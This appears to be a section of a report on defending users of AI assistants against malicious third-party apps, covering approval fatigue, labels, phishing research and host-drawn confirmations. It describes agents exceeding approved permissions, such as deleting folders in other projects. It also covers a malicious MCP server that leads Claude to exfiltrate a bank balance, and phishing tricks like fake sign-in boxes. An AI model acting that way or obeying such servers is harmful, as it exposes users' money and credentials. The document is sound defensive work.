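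"Always Allow" can hide even more, because the user approves future calls without seeing them. Someone who chooses it for an email tool after sending a brochure to one customer has also allowed the tool to send any file to anyone. Li and colleagues collected 50 real working sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 went beyond what the developer had previously agreed to, for example by deleting a folder in a different project. A standing permission for the tool would have let all 291 through without a prompt. An app can also change after the user approves it, which makes permanent approval even riskier.

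### How a server can exploit fatigue

A dishonest server can tire the user on purpose by splitting a simple job into many small tool calls, each of which needs approval. A hotel server might have separate tools for checking dates, loading photos, converting currency and looking up breakfast times. After a dozen harmless requests, the user sees one that would add a paid membership. Each earlier request was honest, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

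The server also has some control over when the user sees a form. It is allowed to send one only while it is handling a request, but it can influence how long that takes. It could delay a question about sharing data until the user has picked a room and entered the guests' names and is about to pay. Refusing at that point seems to put the booking at risk.

Requests can also seem routine because they fit the task so well. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) built a malicious weather server that got Claude to fetch the user's balance from a genuine banking server and send it to an outside address. The stated purpose was to give personalised advice. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation at every step, including before it sent the balance. Croce and South assumed that a user would click through, and did not test this on anyone. The approval rates suggest that many people wouldn't question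 why a weather app needed their bank balance, though some surely would.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that deliberately cause approval fatigue or show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. It also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight.

### Asking less often

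The obvious remedy is for the host to drop prompts for actions that a sandbox makes harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that in one snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Sandboxing works well for editing files in a project folder, but it can't make a hotel booking harmless.

Fewer prompts may not make people more careful with the rest. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten for the user, including all seven that went too far. These users approved 46.1% of the seven, compared with 40.3% among people who had to review all 18 actions. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Cutting hundreds of prompts to ten might help more than cutting 18 to ten. But each time the host removes a prompt, the user loses a chance to notice a mistake, so the action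 should at least be easy to find and undo afterwards. The software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action and work out what had happened.

Hosts can also reserve prompts for risky actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this as making low-risk actions "frictionless" and stopping higher-risk ones for review. Microsoft has argued for a similar approach.

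Deciding what counts as risky is difficult. Human reviewers who rated 125 agent actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their names and descriptions into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had banned a category, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Those tools had ordinary descriptions, and a dishonest developer could write misleading ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, labels attached to a tool can determine whether a call needs approval in Codex. Under MCP the server supplies those labels, so a host should not rely on them alone for anything that costs money.

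### Asking better questions

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better dialogs lead to better decisions. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four designs, and each person made 12 decisions.

| What the dialog showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
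| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, though the combined statement saved a few seconds. For the hotel, the best design might read: "You asked for a room under €150. This booking costs €187 with the cleaning fee and cannot be refunded."

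The best dialog took people about twice as long as the short one, and they found it considerably more demanding. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably kept people alert. Someone who sees a detailed dialog 50 times without finding anything wrong may stop reading it. These dialogs therefore seem best suited to a few important decisions, such as payments.

A host can also make people pay more attention, for example by changing how a prompt looks or making the user wait before pressing "Allow". Vance and colleagues' results support changing the appearance, since the effect lasted for three weeks. But if genuine prompts keep changing, users will find it harder to spot a fake one inside a hotel card, so a host could keep the frame and position fixed and vary only the contents. Delays annoy people most when the request is harmless, and annoyed users may turn the prompts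 off.

### Limits set in advance

Users can also set rules beforehand, which lets them think calmly and decide only once. Yan tested this with a third group, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these users blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who were asked to approve every action.

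The main reason is that the people who wrote rules rarely made firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they then approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel protected, or a prompt they had requested looked more legitimate. The comparison isn't quite even, because anyone who chose "never" didn't see those prompts.

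Li and colleagues had better results with narrower permissions. Their system, ConLeash, waits for a real request and then offers choices such as allowing searches only in the current folder. It asks again when a later call exceeds the permission granted. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

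The two studies may differ because a concrete request is easier to judge than a general category. "Never spend money" is too strict for someone booking a trip, and "allow" is too loose, so people pick "ask". Most people could set a limit like "this hotel, these dates, up to €300" without much thought. The main drawback of such specific limits is that somebody has to design sensible ones for every kind of task, and software has to interpret each call well enough to apply them. ConLeash's tests also assumed that servers were not malicious, so they don't show whether it would stop a server that misrepresents what its tool does.

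### Letting software approve

Assistant makers increasingly have a second model handle routine approvals. With Auto-review, Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often than when users approve actions themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had mostly approved. Its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

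Automated permission checkers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A booking assistant could make the same mistake by treating "find me somewhere nice" as permission to reserve a suite.

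When Li and colleagues ran their 50 recorded sessions through auto mode, it caught only 6 of the 291 calls that exceeded earlier permissions. Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so it is unlikely to stop an ordinary file operation in the wrong project. It would probably allow €24 of flexible cancellation to be added to a hotel booking for the same reason.

This matters beyond programming because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Someone booking a trip through Claude may then see far fewer than 17 questions. But Anthropic's published safety figures cover only Claude Code, and there is little public evidence on how well the automatic check recognises a purchase the user didn't want.

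## How to label third-party content, and what browser research shows

As assistants ask for approval less often, users depend more on what they can see, such as the name above a hotel card. Browser makers have tried for decades to show people who they are dealing with, but most of their indicators helped little. Assistant makers are now reusing some of those designs, so browser research is a useful guide to what may fail.

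### What a label has to do

Suppose a card in ChatGPT asks for a password, and the label above it names a company called Lisbon Rooms. Four things have to go right before the label protects anyone:

- The user sees the label.
- The user understands it, which means knowing that Lisbon Rooms made everything in the card, including the password box.
- Lisbon Rooms can't forge, cover or remove it.
- The label is on the screen when the user decides whether to type.

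Preventing forgery is mostly an engineering problem, and browsers have done it fairly well. But people have usually missed or misunderstood browser labels, because they are busy with something else when the labels appear.

### The area that only the browser can draw

A browser draws the strip at the top of its window, which holds the address bar, and no website can draw over it. A website can put anything below the strip, including a picture of a padlock or of a whole browser window.

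This boundary protects only people who know where it is. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) reported that some of its 22 participants thought a padlock mattered more inside the page than in the browser's own interface. Another participant trusted the small icon beside the address because such icons "cannot be copied". But any website can choose that icon, so the browser was showing the website's picture in an area that people should have been able to trust. ChatGPT's label has a similar weakness, because ChatGPT draws the label but the developer supplies the name and logo.

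A page that goes full screen removes the boundary altogether, because it covers the address bar and can then draw a fake one showing any address. Browsers briefly show a notice explaining how to exit, but once it fades, the page controls the whole screen. Many phone browsers have a milder form of this problem because they hide the address bar while the user scrolls.

In ChatGPT, the boundary is hard to see even at normal size. A label above a card can scroll away with the conversation, whereas a browser's address bar usually stays in place. Under OpenAI's design guidelines, a card can be as tall as a phone's display, with its main buttons at the bottom. Someone who scrolls down to press "Reserve" on a tall card may no longer see who made it.

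A dishonest company could also leave a gap halfway down a borderless card and draw a second label below it with ChatGPT's name. The real label would still be at the top, but the lower half would look like a separate message from ChatGPT. The host could reduce both problems by drawing a border around the card and keeping the label on screen while any part of the card is visible.

When an app's view fills the screen, ChatGPT still shows its own close button and typing box. OpenAI's guidelines list the app's name and icon in the layout of an ordinary card but not in the full-screen layout. If ChatGPT follows that layout exactly, it adds only the close button and typing box, which make the app's page look like part of ChatGPT.

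### What people look at instead

Dhamija and colleagues showed each participant 19 websites, 12 of them fake, and asked which ones were genuine. Participants misjudged 40% of the sites on average, even though they were looking for fakes. The five people who judged the sites only by the contents of the page, never looking at the address bar, had the five lowest scores.

The most successful fake, which fooled 20 of the 22 participants, was a copy of a bank's home page with the double-v spelling of "west" that Jackson and colleagues also tested. Many participants reloaded the page to watch its animation of a bear again. Some took the animation as a sign that the site was genuine because they thought it would be hard to copy, although copying it takes no more effort than copying the text.

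This way of judging also hurt honest companies. In the study, 77% of participants thought a genuine page from the broker E\*Trade was fake. The page was plain, and its address belonged to another company. Users could likewise distrust an honest hotel because its card looks a bit rough, and trust a thief whose card is well designed.

Nine years later, people were still bad at spotting phishing sites. In *Why phishing still works*, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) tracked participants' eyes as they tried to identify fake sites in newer browsers. Participants caught only 53% of the fakes and spent very little time looking at the browser's security signs.

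### When a sign of safety disappears

Many security signs rely on users noticing that a fake lacks them. A genuine bank page has a padlock, for example, so a customer who sees no padlock should stop. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people do stop.

The researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank, mostly university students, and gave them online banking tasks. Some used their own accounts, while others played a doctor with a test account. At three of the logins, the researchers removed a sign of safety or added a warning, and recorded whether people still entered their passwords.

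| What people saw when they logged in | Everyone who entered a password | Those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock and no "https" in the address | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal image either | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page security warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals fall because the researchers left out people whose behaviour they could not confirm.

The warning stopped about half of the participants, and nearly two-thirds of those with their own money at stake. It always came last, when some people may already have been suspicious, and it was new to most of them, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. Still, nobody stopped when the padlock disappeared, so the order is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

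Warnings that interrupt people do not always work. Dhamija and colleagues also showed their participants a small dialog about a suspicious certificate, with the option to accept already selected, and 15 of the 22 pressed "OK" without reading it. Schechter and colleagues' warning filled the page, recommended leaving, and made people choose to continue. Akhawe and Felt's figures from real browsers suggest that such warnings can work very well, since most people who saw a malware or phishing warning turned back.

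### Why browsers dropped the company name

For about a decade, a company could pay for a certificate that put its legal name in the address bar, once it had passed checks that took days or weeks. These certificates turned the address bar green in Jackson and colleagues' experiment. The idea seems reasonable because "PayPal, Inc." is easier to understand than a web address.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a Google experiment that compared two groups of Chrome users, each with millions of people, over two weeks in January 2019. Chrome hid the company name from one group and showed it to the other. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have been more reluctant to enter information.

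On sites with these certificates, people submitted forms at almost the same rate with the name (43.45%) as without it (43.49%). They were also about as likely to let Chrome fill in their credit card details. The group without the name visited one of the 20 most popular sites somewhat less. The clearest change was that this group opened Chrome's panel of site information less often, perhaps because the name was a large target that people had clicked by accident.

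Chrome hid the name on genuine sites, so the experiment shows what happens when a fake is perfect except for the missing name. The name might help more on a site that already looks odd, but people most need help when the fake is perfect.

The researchers also ran surveys in which the name was present but something about it was wrong. Americans saw a PayPal login page, and British participants saw one from the bank HSBC. Some versions gave the company's country as Mexico, Russia or Brazil. At most 8% of the Americans and 5% of the British participants in any group mentioned the strange country code. One participant who mentioned it wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

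The names were also weaker proof of identity than people might think. One security researcher set up a company called "Identity Verified" and got a certificate in that name. Another registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the real payments company. Accurate names could be confusing too, since visitors to the budgeting site Mint saw the name of its owner, Intuit.

Apple's Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018. In late 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel that opens only when the user clicks. This was the right decision on the evidence, because the name took up valuable space and helped some dishonest sites look official.

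### Names that are present but wrong

A phishing card from Lisbon Rooms in ChatGPT would still have the label "Lisbon Rooms" above it, so the user would only have to notice that the name didn't fit the request. This is an advantage over the browser's company name, where the user has to notice that the name is missing.

People are also bad at identifying a website from its address. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page at an address that belonged to TinyURL, a link-shortening service. When asked to identify the website, 85% said it was Google, and only 13% correctly named TinyURL. The researchers tried seven designs for the address bar. Most made the real domain stand out, and one showed only the domain. None made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

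Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, found that people are confident they can tell who runs a site from its address, but that various tricks fool them. ChatGPT's label may work better than a web address, because a plain company name like "Lisbon Rooms" takes no special knowledge to read. But many people in the login survey didn't check the address, because a familiar-looking page had already convinced them. A perfect copy of ChatGPT's sign-in box could convince people in the same way.

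### Why Chrome replaced the padlock

The padlock meant only that nobody on the network could read or change what passed between the browser and the website. A fraudulent website could have one too.

*Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey that asked 1,329 Chrome users, as they browsed, what the browser's symbols meant. Almost everyone who saw the green padlock connected it with security. Of those who saw the small sheet of paper that marked an unprotected page, only 21% said it meant the page was not secure, and a few thought it meant the page was secure. Most participants were technology enthusiasts, so the general public probably understood less.

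The researchers then tested 40 icons, made from eight shapes in five colours, but found no clear winners. The wording beside the icon made more difference. When a black circle appeared beside "http", 40% of people said they would feel "not at all safe" on the site, compared with 58% when the same circle appeared beside "Not secure". These answers describe how people thought they would feel, not what they would do, but they suggest that a short phrase explains more than a symbol.

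Chrome adopted the new icons and for a time put the word "Secure" beside the padlock. This solved one problem, but the word arguably made people more likely to mistake a secure connection for a trustworthy site.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark confirmed this confusion in a later survey of 1,880 Chrome users. Only 11% understood the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging an unfamiliar shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it called the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

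The browser padlock eventually stopped distinguishing good sites from bad ones. According to TechSpot, only 14% of the top million websites used secure connections (HTTPS) in 2013, but by 2023 over 95% of the pages people loaded in Chrome on Windows did. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes Google as saying that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS", so they displayed the padlock too.

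Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would replace the padlock with a symbol that looks like a pair of sliders and opens the site's settings. Google said that a neutral symbol would not suggest that a page was trustworthy, and that people would be more likely to realise they could click it (reproduced in BetaNews' *Google is changing the lock icon in Chrome*). Chrome still warns people about insecure connections.

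Thompson and colleagues illustrated this approach with a car dashboard. A car has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light, because drivers would soon stop looking at a light that was always on. A green tick on every approved app in an assistant would be like an "engine OK" light. Within a year or two, nearly every card would have a tick, including those of any dishonest companies that got through review, and many users would think the tick meant more than it did.

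Some evidence suggests that people do respond to padlocks. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 74% of people who saw a shop with a padlock said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% of those who saw the same shop without one. But the survey asked them to judge whether the shop was trustworthy, which prompted them to look for clues, and even then only about a quarter of those who saw no padlock mentioned that it was missing. In the bank logins, people were trying to look up account details, such as the date of their last statement, which is closer to how someone would use a hotel card.

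### Labels in today's assistants

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) requires views to be clearly attributed to their developer, and lists misleading views among the risks companies should watch for. An ordinary ChatGPT card shows this attribution with the app's name and icon. The whitepaper also covers custom apps, which an administrator can add to a company's workspace. OpenAI does not vet or certify these, so an employee may see a name that nobody outside the company has checked.

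The Model Context Protocol requires hosts to make clear which server is requesting information, but only when the server sends a form or link through elicitation. The MCP Apps specification has no matching rule for views and only advises hosts to indicate their boundaries. A host could therefore put the server's name above a form and nothing above a view, even though a view gives a dishonest company far more freedom.

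Claude, Goose and other hosts can each choose their own labels for views, so a card with a clear label in one assistant may have a faint one in another. This makes it harder for people to learn a habit that works everywhere. Browsers had the same problem in 2016, when Felt and colleagues compared nine desktop and mobile browsers and found different symbols for the same situation. One browser showed a green shield whether or not the connection was secure.

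OpenClaw avoids part of the problem in Slack and Discord by opening views in a separate window. Users have to leave the conversation to see the company's page, which is less convenient but makes the change fairly obvious.

In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment on advertising in chat, "Sponsored" labels helped people identify the promoted books but barely changed which books they chose. This result may not carry over to phishing, because knowing who made a password box should matter more than knowing who paid to promote a book. But it does mean a host shouldn't count a label as a success just because users can remember it.

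### What a name proves

The host can identify which server a card came from, because it fetched the card itself. Fetching the card doesn't establish who runs that server, and a name doesn't show whether the operator is honest. Users may nevertheless take a label such as "Lisbon Rooms" as proof of the card's source, the operator's identity and the operator's honesty.

A host can show different kinds of names, and each has drawbacks.

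| What the label shows | What it proves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A name that the developer chose | Very little unless somebody checks it | An attacker can pick a name like "Official PayPal" |
| The server's web address | Which domain the card came from | People misread addresses or don't look at them |
| A legal name that somebody has checked | That a company with this name exists | Two companies can share a name, and customers may know only the brand |

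The best label is probably the familiar brand name, with a check that the developer represents the brand. This takes more work than showing whatever the developer typed, but the alternatives leave most of the checking to the user.

The browser research favours labelling unchecked apps with a plain negative statement, such as "ChatGPT has not verified who made this". Like "Not secure" in Chrome, this label marks the exception and identifies the problem. If most of the apps people used were unverified, they would see the label constantly and stop reading it.

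Another problem with positive badges is that a view can draw its own. A card could show a "Verified" tick next to the password box, just as phishing sites put padlocks in their pages. *Deceit and Deception*, a large study of phishing, found that logos from outside organisations made sites with deceptive addresses seem more authentic. A host can forbid such logos, but users will still see any it misses.

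### Pictures that a forger cannot know

One way to prevent forgery is to show users something a forger wouldn't know. In the 2000s, Bank of America, Yahoo and others asked customers to choose a personal picture, such as a sailing boat, which appeared above the password box at every login. The banks told customers not to enter their password if the picture was missing.

Schechter and colleagues studied a bank that showed each customer a personal picture at login. They replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature. The notice misspelled "maintenance", and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

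*Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007), a blog post about the experiment, attributes the result to inconsistent websites. PayPal had several different login pages at the time, so a customer who saw no picture could reasonably assume they were on another version of the page. Assistants also change their appearance often, and an "upgrade" notice would not seem strange in ChatGPT.

The pictures may also have made some people less careful. One participant ignored the full-page warning because he then saw the right picture. Several banks had encouraged this by wrongly telling customers that the picture showed it was safe to log in. An attacker intercepting the connection between the customer and the bank could fetch the picture from the bank and show it to the customer.

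A picture would be harder to steal in an assistant. ChatGPT could show the user's sailing boat beside its own prompts, and the sandbox would stop a view from reading it, so a forger would have to guess the picture or get the user to reveal it. But the user would still need to notice that a fake prompt had no boat, and the bank experiment gives little reason to expect that. A host might add a personal picture as a small extra protection for careful users, but should not rely on it to protect everyone else.

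### Should apps look like the assistant?

OpenAI wants apps to look like part of ChatGPT. Its strongest reason is that people, especially those with poor eyesight, find a familiar design easier to use. Someone comparing flights, hotels and trains in one conversation would otherwise face three button styles and three text sizes.

Security is also an argument for the native look. If honest companies used their own styles by convention, a dishonest one could ignore the convention and copy ChatGPT's style. The user would then have to notice that the card lacked a company's own style, and people are bad at noticing what is missing. Jackson and colleagues' participants didn't even notice when a fake window was in the wrong colours.

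People look at the contents of a page far more than at the signs around it, which is an argument for making third-party cards look different from the assistant's own interface. Users may overlook a small label above a card, so the card's own appearance should show where it came from. A hotel card in the hotel's colours and typeface constantly reminds the user that another company is involved. A genuine ChatGPT prompt would then look different from the third-party content around it.

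Both designs have merits, and a host can partly combine them. It could let companies use ChatGPT's text sizes and buttons while drawing its own coloured frame around each of their views. A dishonest company couldn't remove the frame, so this avoids the main weakness of relying on a convention. However, people might stop noticing the frame after a month, and it would make the conversation look more cluttered.

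An experiment could settle much of this. A host would randomly assign users to see either native cards or cards in the companies' own styles, each with or without a frame. Testing the frame and the style separately would help avoid mistaking the benefit of one for the benefit of the other. The experiment would need to run for several weeks so that the novelty wore off.

Participants would have to use their own accounts for things they wanted to do. In the bank experiment, people who played a role took more risks than people who used their own accounts, so a test with pretend passwords could make every design look worse than it is. After a few weeks, a harmless test card would ask users to sign in to ChatGPT again. The host would record whether they started typing, without collecting what they typed, and then explain the test. The host would also measure how quickly people finished ordinary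 tasks, how many mistakes they made, and whether they could name the company behind a card.

If people were equally likely to type their passwords into every version, OpenAI would have a good case for keeping the native look and putting its effort into warnings. If the frame halved the number of people who typed their passwords and slowed people down by only a second or two, leaving it out would be difficult to justify. If company styles made people slightly safer but led people with poor eyesight to make more mistakes, the result would be the hardest to act on, because the host would have to decide how many extra mistakes it would accept to prevent one stolen password.

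## Limiting what third parties can draw and ask for

Labels only help people who read them. A host can also prevent some deceptions from appearing by limiting what outside companies can draw and by handling payments and passwords itself.

Suppose a dishonest company called Lisbon Rooms uses five tricks in its hotel card:

- A fake ChatGPT sign-in box asks for the user's password.
- A box for €18 of travel protection is already ticked.
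- "Reserve with breakfast" is a large blue button, while "Room only" is faint grey text.
- A line reads "Only 2 rooms left", although forty are free.
- The button reads "Reserve for €140", but pressing it sends a booking request for €187.

How many of these tricks still work depends on who draws the card.

### Free HTML

With MCP Apps, Lisbon Rooms writes the whole page, so it can use all five tricks. The sandbox stops the page from reading the conversation but doesn't prevent these tricks.

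Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* places raw HTML at the most flexible end of its range of designs and warns of "significant security (XSS) and styling risks". In XSS, or cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs inside someone else's page. MCP Apps uses frames to prevent this, so the security objection is weaker there than for a host that pastes HTML straight into its own page.

### Components that the host draws

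Google's A2UI is an open protocol in which the third party sends a description of an interface instead of a page. The description might list a heading, a photo and a button, and the host draws them with its own components. Google's *Introducing A2UI* calls this "a declarative data format, not executable code".

The host and the third party agree on a catalogue of components. According to A2UI's *Catalogs*, the basic catalogue has 18 components, including text, images, buttons, checkboxes and sliders. A host can add its own components or replace the whole set. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) removed the setting for brand colours, which leaves the styling to the host.

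Lisbon Rooms can therefore no longer choose faint grey text. It can still make "Reserve with breakfast" a primary button and "Room only" a borderless button that looks like a link, because the basic catalogue offers both styles.

A remote agent can also still show a sign-in box that asks for the user's password. Google Cloud argues that a remote agent can't "steal credentials through a UI widget", but this is right only about code that copies a saved password. Version 0.10 of A2UI's basic catalogue has a text field that hides what the user types and a lock icon to put beside it. Because the host draws the box in its own style, it could be more convincing than an imitation.

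A2UI also has an optional setting that makes the host send everything in a form with each later message to the agent that created the form. If someone types a password, decides not to submit the form, and then asks that agent another question, the host sends the password along with the question.

A pre-ticked box is just as easy to build. The specification's example contact form has "Subscribe to our newsletter" already selected. This is probably only sample data, but it shows that the format allows preselected choices.

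The price trick works because a button's label and the request it sends are separate fields, and A2UI doesn't check that they match. A button can also have a separate label for screen readers, which overrides the visible one. This helps when the visible label is unclear, but it would also let Lisbon Rooms show "Reserve with breakfast" on a button that a blind customer's screen reader reads as "Room only".

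A narrower catalogue protects users much better. A2UI gives the example of a flight card that takes the fare as a number, which the host then formats. A host could similarly define a hotel card with fixed places for the name, total price and cancellation terms, and write the button text itself. Lisbon Rooms would then have nowhere to put a sign-in box, a pre-ticked extra or a faint option to refuse.

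The host would have to choose the fields carefully. In A2UI's flight card, only the flight number is required, so an airline could leave out the fare. And if the hotel name field accepts any text, Lisbon Rooms could enter its name as "Lisbon Rooms (only 2 left!)".

### Forms and plain data

The forms that hosts draw for MCP servers are more limited than a general catalogue, because a server can't add pictures, colours or buttons. It therefore can't make one button more prominent than another. A fake sign-in box can be only a single text field with a suspicious label, but a server can still tick a box in advance by setting a default value.

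A form can also push users to buy an extra by offering only paid options. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol lets a server require the user to select at least one item from a list. Lisbon Rooms could ask "Which protection would you like?" and offer only "Basic, €18" and "Full, €32". The user can decline the whole form, but may think that this would cancel the booking. A host could prevent this by adding "None of these" to any list that mentions a price.

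In the most restrictive design, the third party sends only data. Lisbon Rooms sends the price, fees and cancellation terms for each room, and the host decides how to present them. Lisbon Rooms can't draw a box or button, and the host can add the cleaning fee to the price before showing it to the user.

Even with this restriction, the company can create false urgency. It can send "rooms left: 2" as a number or write "prices rise tonight" in the room's description, and the model may repeat either claim. The host could remove all free text, but the user would also lose useful details such as "third floor, no lift".

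The company can also send a price of €140 as data and then charge €187. Limiting what it can draw won't prevent that, so the host needs to check the amount at payment.

### Confirmations that the host draws

OpenAI and Anthropic both encourage developers to put some important buttons inside the developers' own cards. OpenAI's design guidelines suggest a card for confirming a booking, and Anthropic's guidelines list "Send" and "Save" among the actions that belong in the app. The host can still show its own dialog after the user presses such a button. OpenAI lists purchases, deletions and sharing sensitive information among the actions that may need further review, and according to its security whitepaper, changes made through custom apps are designed to always require the user's confirmation.

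A dialog protects people only if the third party doesn't write it. The host should take the facts from the structured request, meaning the named values that the view or model sends to the server. For the hotel card, this would work as follows:

1. The user presses "Reserve for €140".
2. The view asks the host to call the booking tool. The request contains the room, the dates, a total of €187 and the value "refundable: no".
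3. The host holds the request and fills in its own template: "Pay €187 to Lisbon Rooms. You cannot get this money back."
4. The user notices the higher price and cancels.

The host wrote that whole sentence and took Lisbon Rooms' name from its own records. For deletion, the host can likewise count the files in the request and write "Delete 30 files", whatever number the server gave. For sharing, it can name the recipient and list what they would receive.

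Microsoft's Copilot has part of this protection. According to Microsoft, it shows users the data it is about to send to an API plugin and lets them refuse. By default, it offers "Always allow" only for requests that fetch information. But developers can write the dialog's text and turn on "Always allow" for requests that change something. Microsoft advises against turning it on for actions with side effects, yet its own example does so for creating a reminder. A dishonest developer could describe a purchase as "Check availability" and rely on people not reading the data below.

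A confirmation drawn by the host can also fail because it lacks the price. MCP lets each server choose the inputs for its tools, so a booking request might contain only an offer number. Hosts could refuse to process a booking unless the request includes the total, currency and refund terms.

Even then, Lisbon Rooms could send €140 in the request and charge €187 to a card it already has on file. The dialog would show the amount in the request, not the amount charged. To prevent this, the host or a payment company has to handle the payment and cap it at the amount the user confirmed. Without that cap, the dialog is useful mostly as evidence in a dispute.

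Protection is weakest when the purchase happens on an outside site. The host can show the web address before opening the checkout, but it can't see the final price. When Model Context Protocol introduced links to such sites, the host could tell only that the user had agreed to open the page, unless the seller's server sent an optional notice that the interaction was complete. The user's bank may ask them to approve the amount in its own app, which would be a better check than anything the assistant can offer.

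### Keeping passwords away from the card and the model

A host can ban password fields in views. Anthropic already asks developers to leave text entry to Claude's chat box, which works well for requests like "somewhere quiet, please". The chat box would be a bad place for a password, though, because anything typed there goes to the model.

Logins therefore belong in the user's ordinary browser. A password manager can help there because it fills in a saved login only on the site where the login is used. If a link leads to a look-alike of the hotel's site, the manager won't offer the login. The user can still type the password by hand, but that is at least an unusual step.

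Assistants that operate a browser themselves create another problem, since they may need to sign in without learning the password. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, announced one solution on 16 July 2026. Suppose Claude is booking a room on a hotel's website:

1. Claude reaches the login page and asks the password manager 1Password for a login, with a short reason.
2. 1Password shows the request in its own desktop app. It treats Claude's reason as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, so that the wording can't imitate 1Password's interface.
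3. The user approves the login, picks another or refuses.
4. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the login and submits the form.
5. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

1Password lets Claude see the name of the login, the username and the websites saved with it, but never the password. Approval lasts only for that session, and 1Password deletes its temporary copy after nine hours at most. Assistant makers could copy the idea of displaying the reason for a request as plain text, which lets a third party explain the request without designing the prompt.

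Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes a beta version for paying Claude users on macOS. It handles passwords and one-time codes but not payment cards, so Claude can use it to sign in to the hotel's site but not to pay for the room. 1Password doesn't stop a user from typing a password into a view or approving a malicious app on a genuine Google page. It also has no control over what Claude does on a site after signing in.

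Password managers have weaknesses too. In August 2025, 1Password said a vulnerability in browser autofill had "no comprehensive technical fix" and gave users the option of a prompt before filling. 1Password (2026) disclosed in November that an attacker had copied some customers' names and email addresses, but not the contents of their vaults. Hanson (2026), in *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack*, reports that the attacker also broke into the system that builds and releases the company's software.

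1Password says its apps and extensions were unaffected. But a list of its customers would help anyone making a fake card that reads "Reconnect 1Password to continue", and a tampered release could do far more damage than one such card. A password manager still seems safer than typing passwords into third-party pages, because it checks the site every time, which people don't do.

### Full screen, clicks, links and repeated requests

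A host can prevent a view from replacing the whole assistant. Claude keeps its chat box visible in full screen and draws its own close button. Microsoft's *User experience guidelines for MCP apps in declarative agents* allow a view only inside the conversation or in a panel beside it. The panel's header shows the agent's name and icon. A fake Copilot window in that panel would sit next to the real conversation, which should make it less convincing.

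On phones, Anthropic also caps the height of a card in the conversation and cuts off anything below the limit. This keeps a card from taking over the screen, but Lisbon Rooms could put its cancellation terms just below the limit. A host could avoid this by adding a notice that part of the card is cut off.

A view could cause an accidental click by showing a "More photos" button and replacing it with "Reserve" just as the user presses. A confirmation dialog catches this, unless the user double-clicks and approves the dialog too. The host could make that less likely by ignoring clicks on the dialog for the first half-second or so. It can't easily add such a delay to buttons inside a free-form HTML page, but it could with a component catalogue, because it draws the buttons itself and can detect when one has just appeared or moved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's design guidelines don't include a delay,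 and there is little evidence about how long it should be.

When a view asks to open a web page, Claude normally shows the address and asks the user to confirm, which the MCP Apps specification doesn't require. According to Anthropic, companies in Claude's directory can declare sites that open without this confirmation, but only when the user has just clicked something. The match has to be exact, so declaring `example.com` does not cover `example.com.attacker.net`. On the web and desktop, Claude can also refuse to open a link while an approval request is waiting, so that a card doesn't send the user elsewhere in the middle of a decision.

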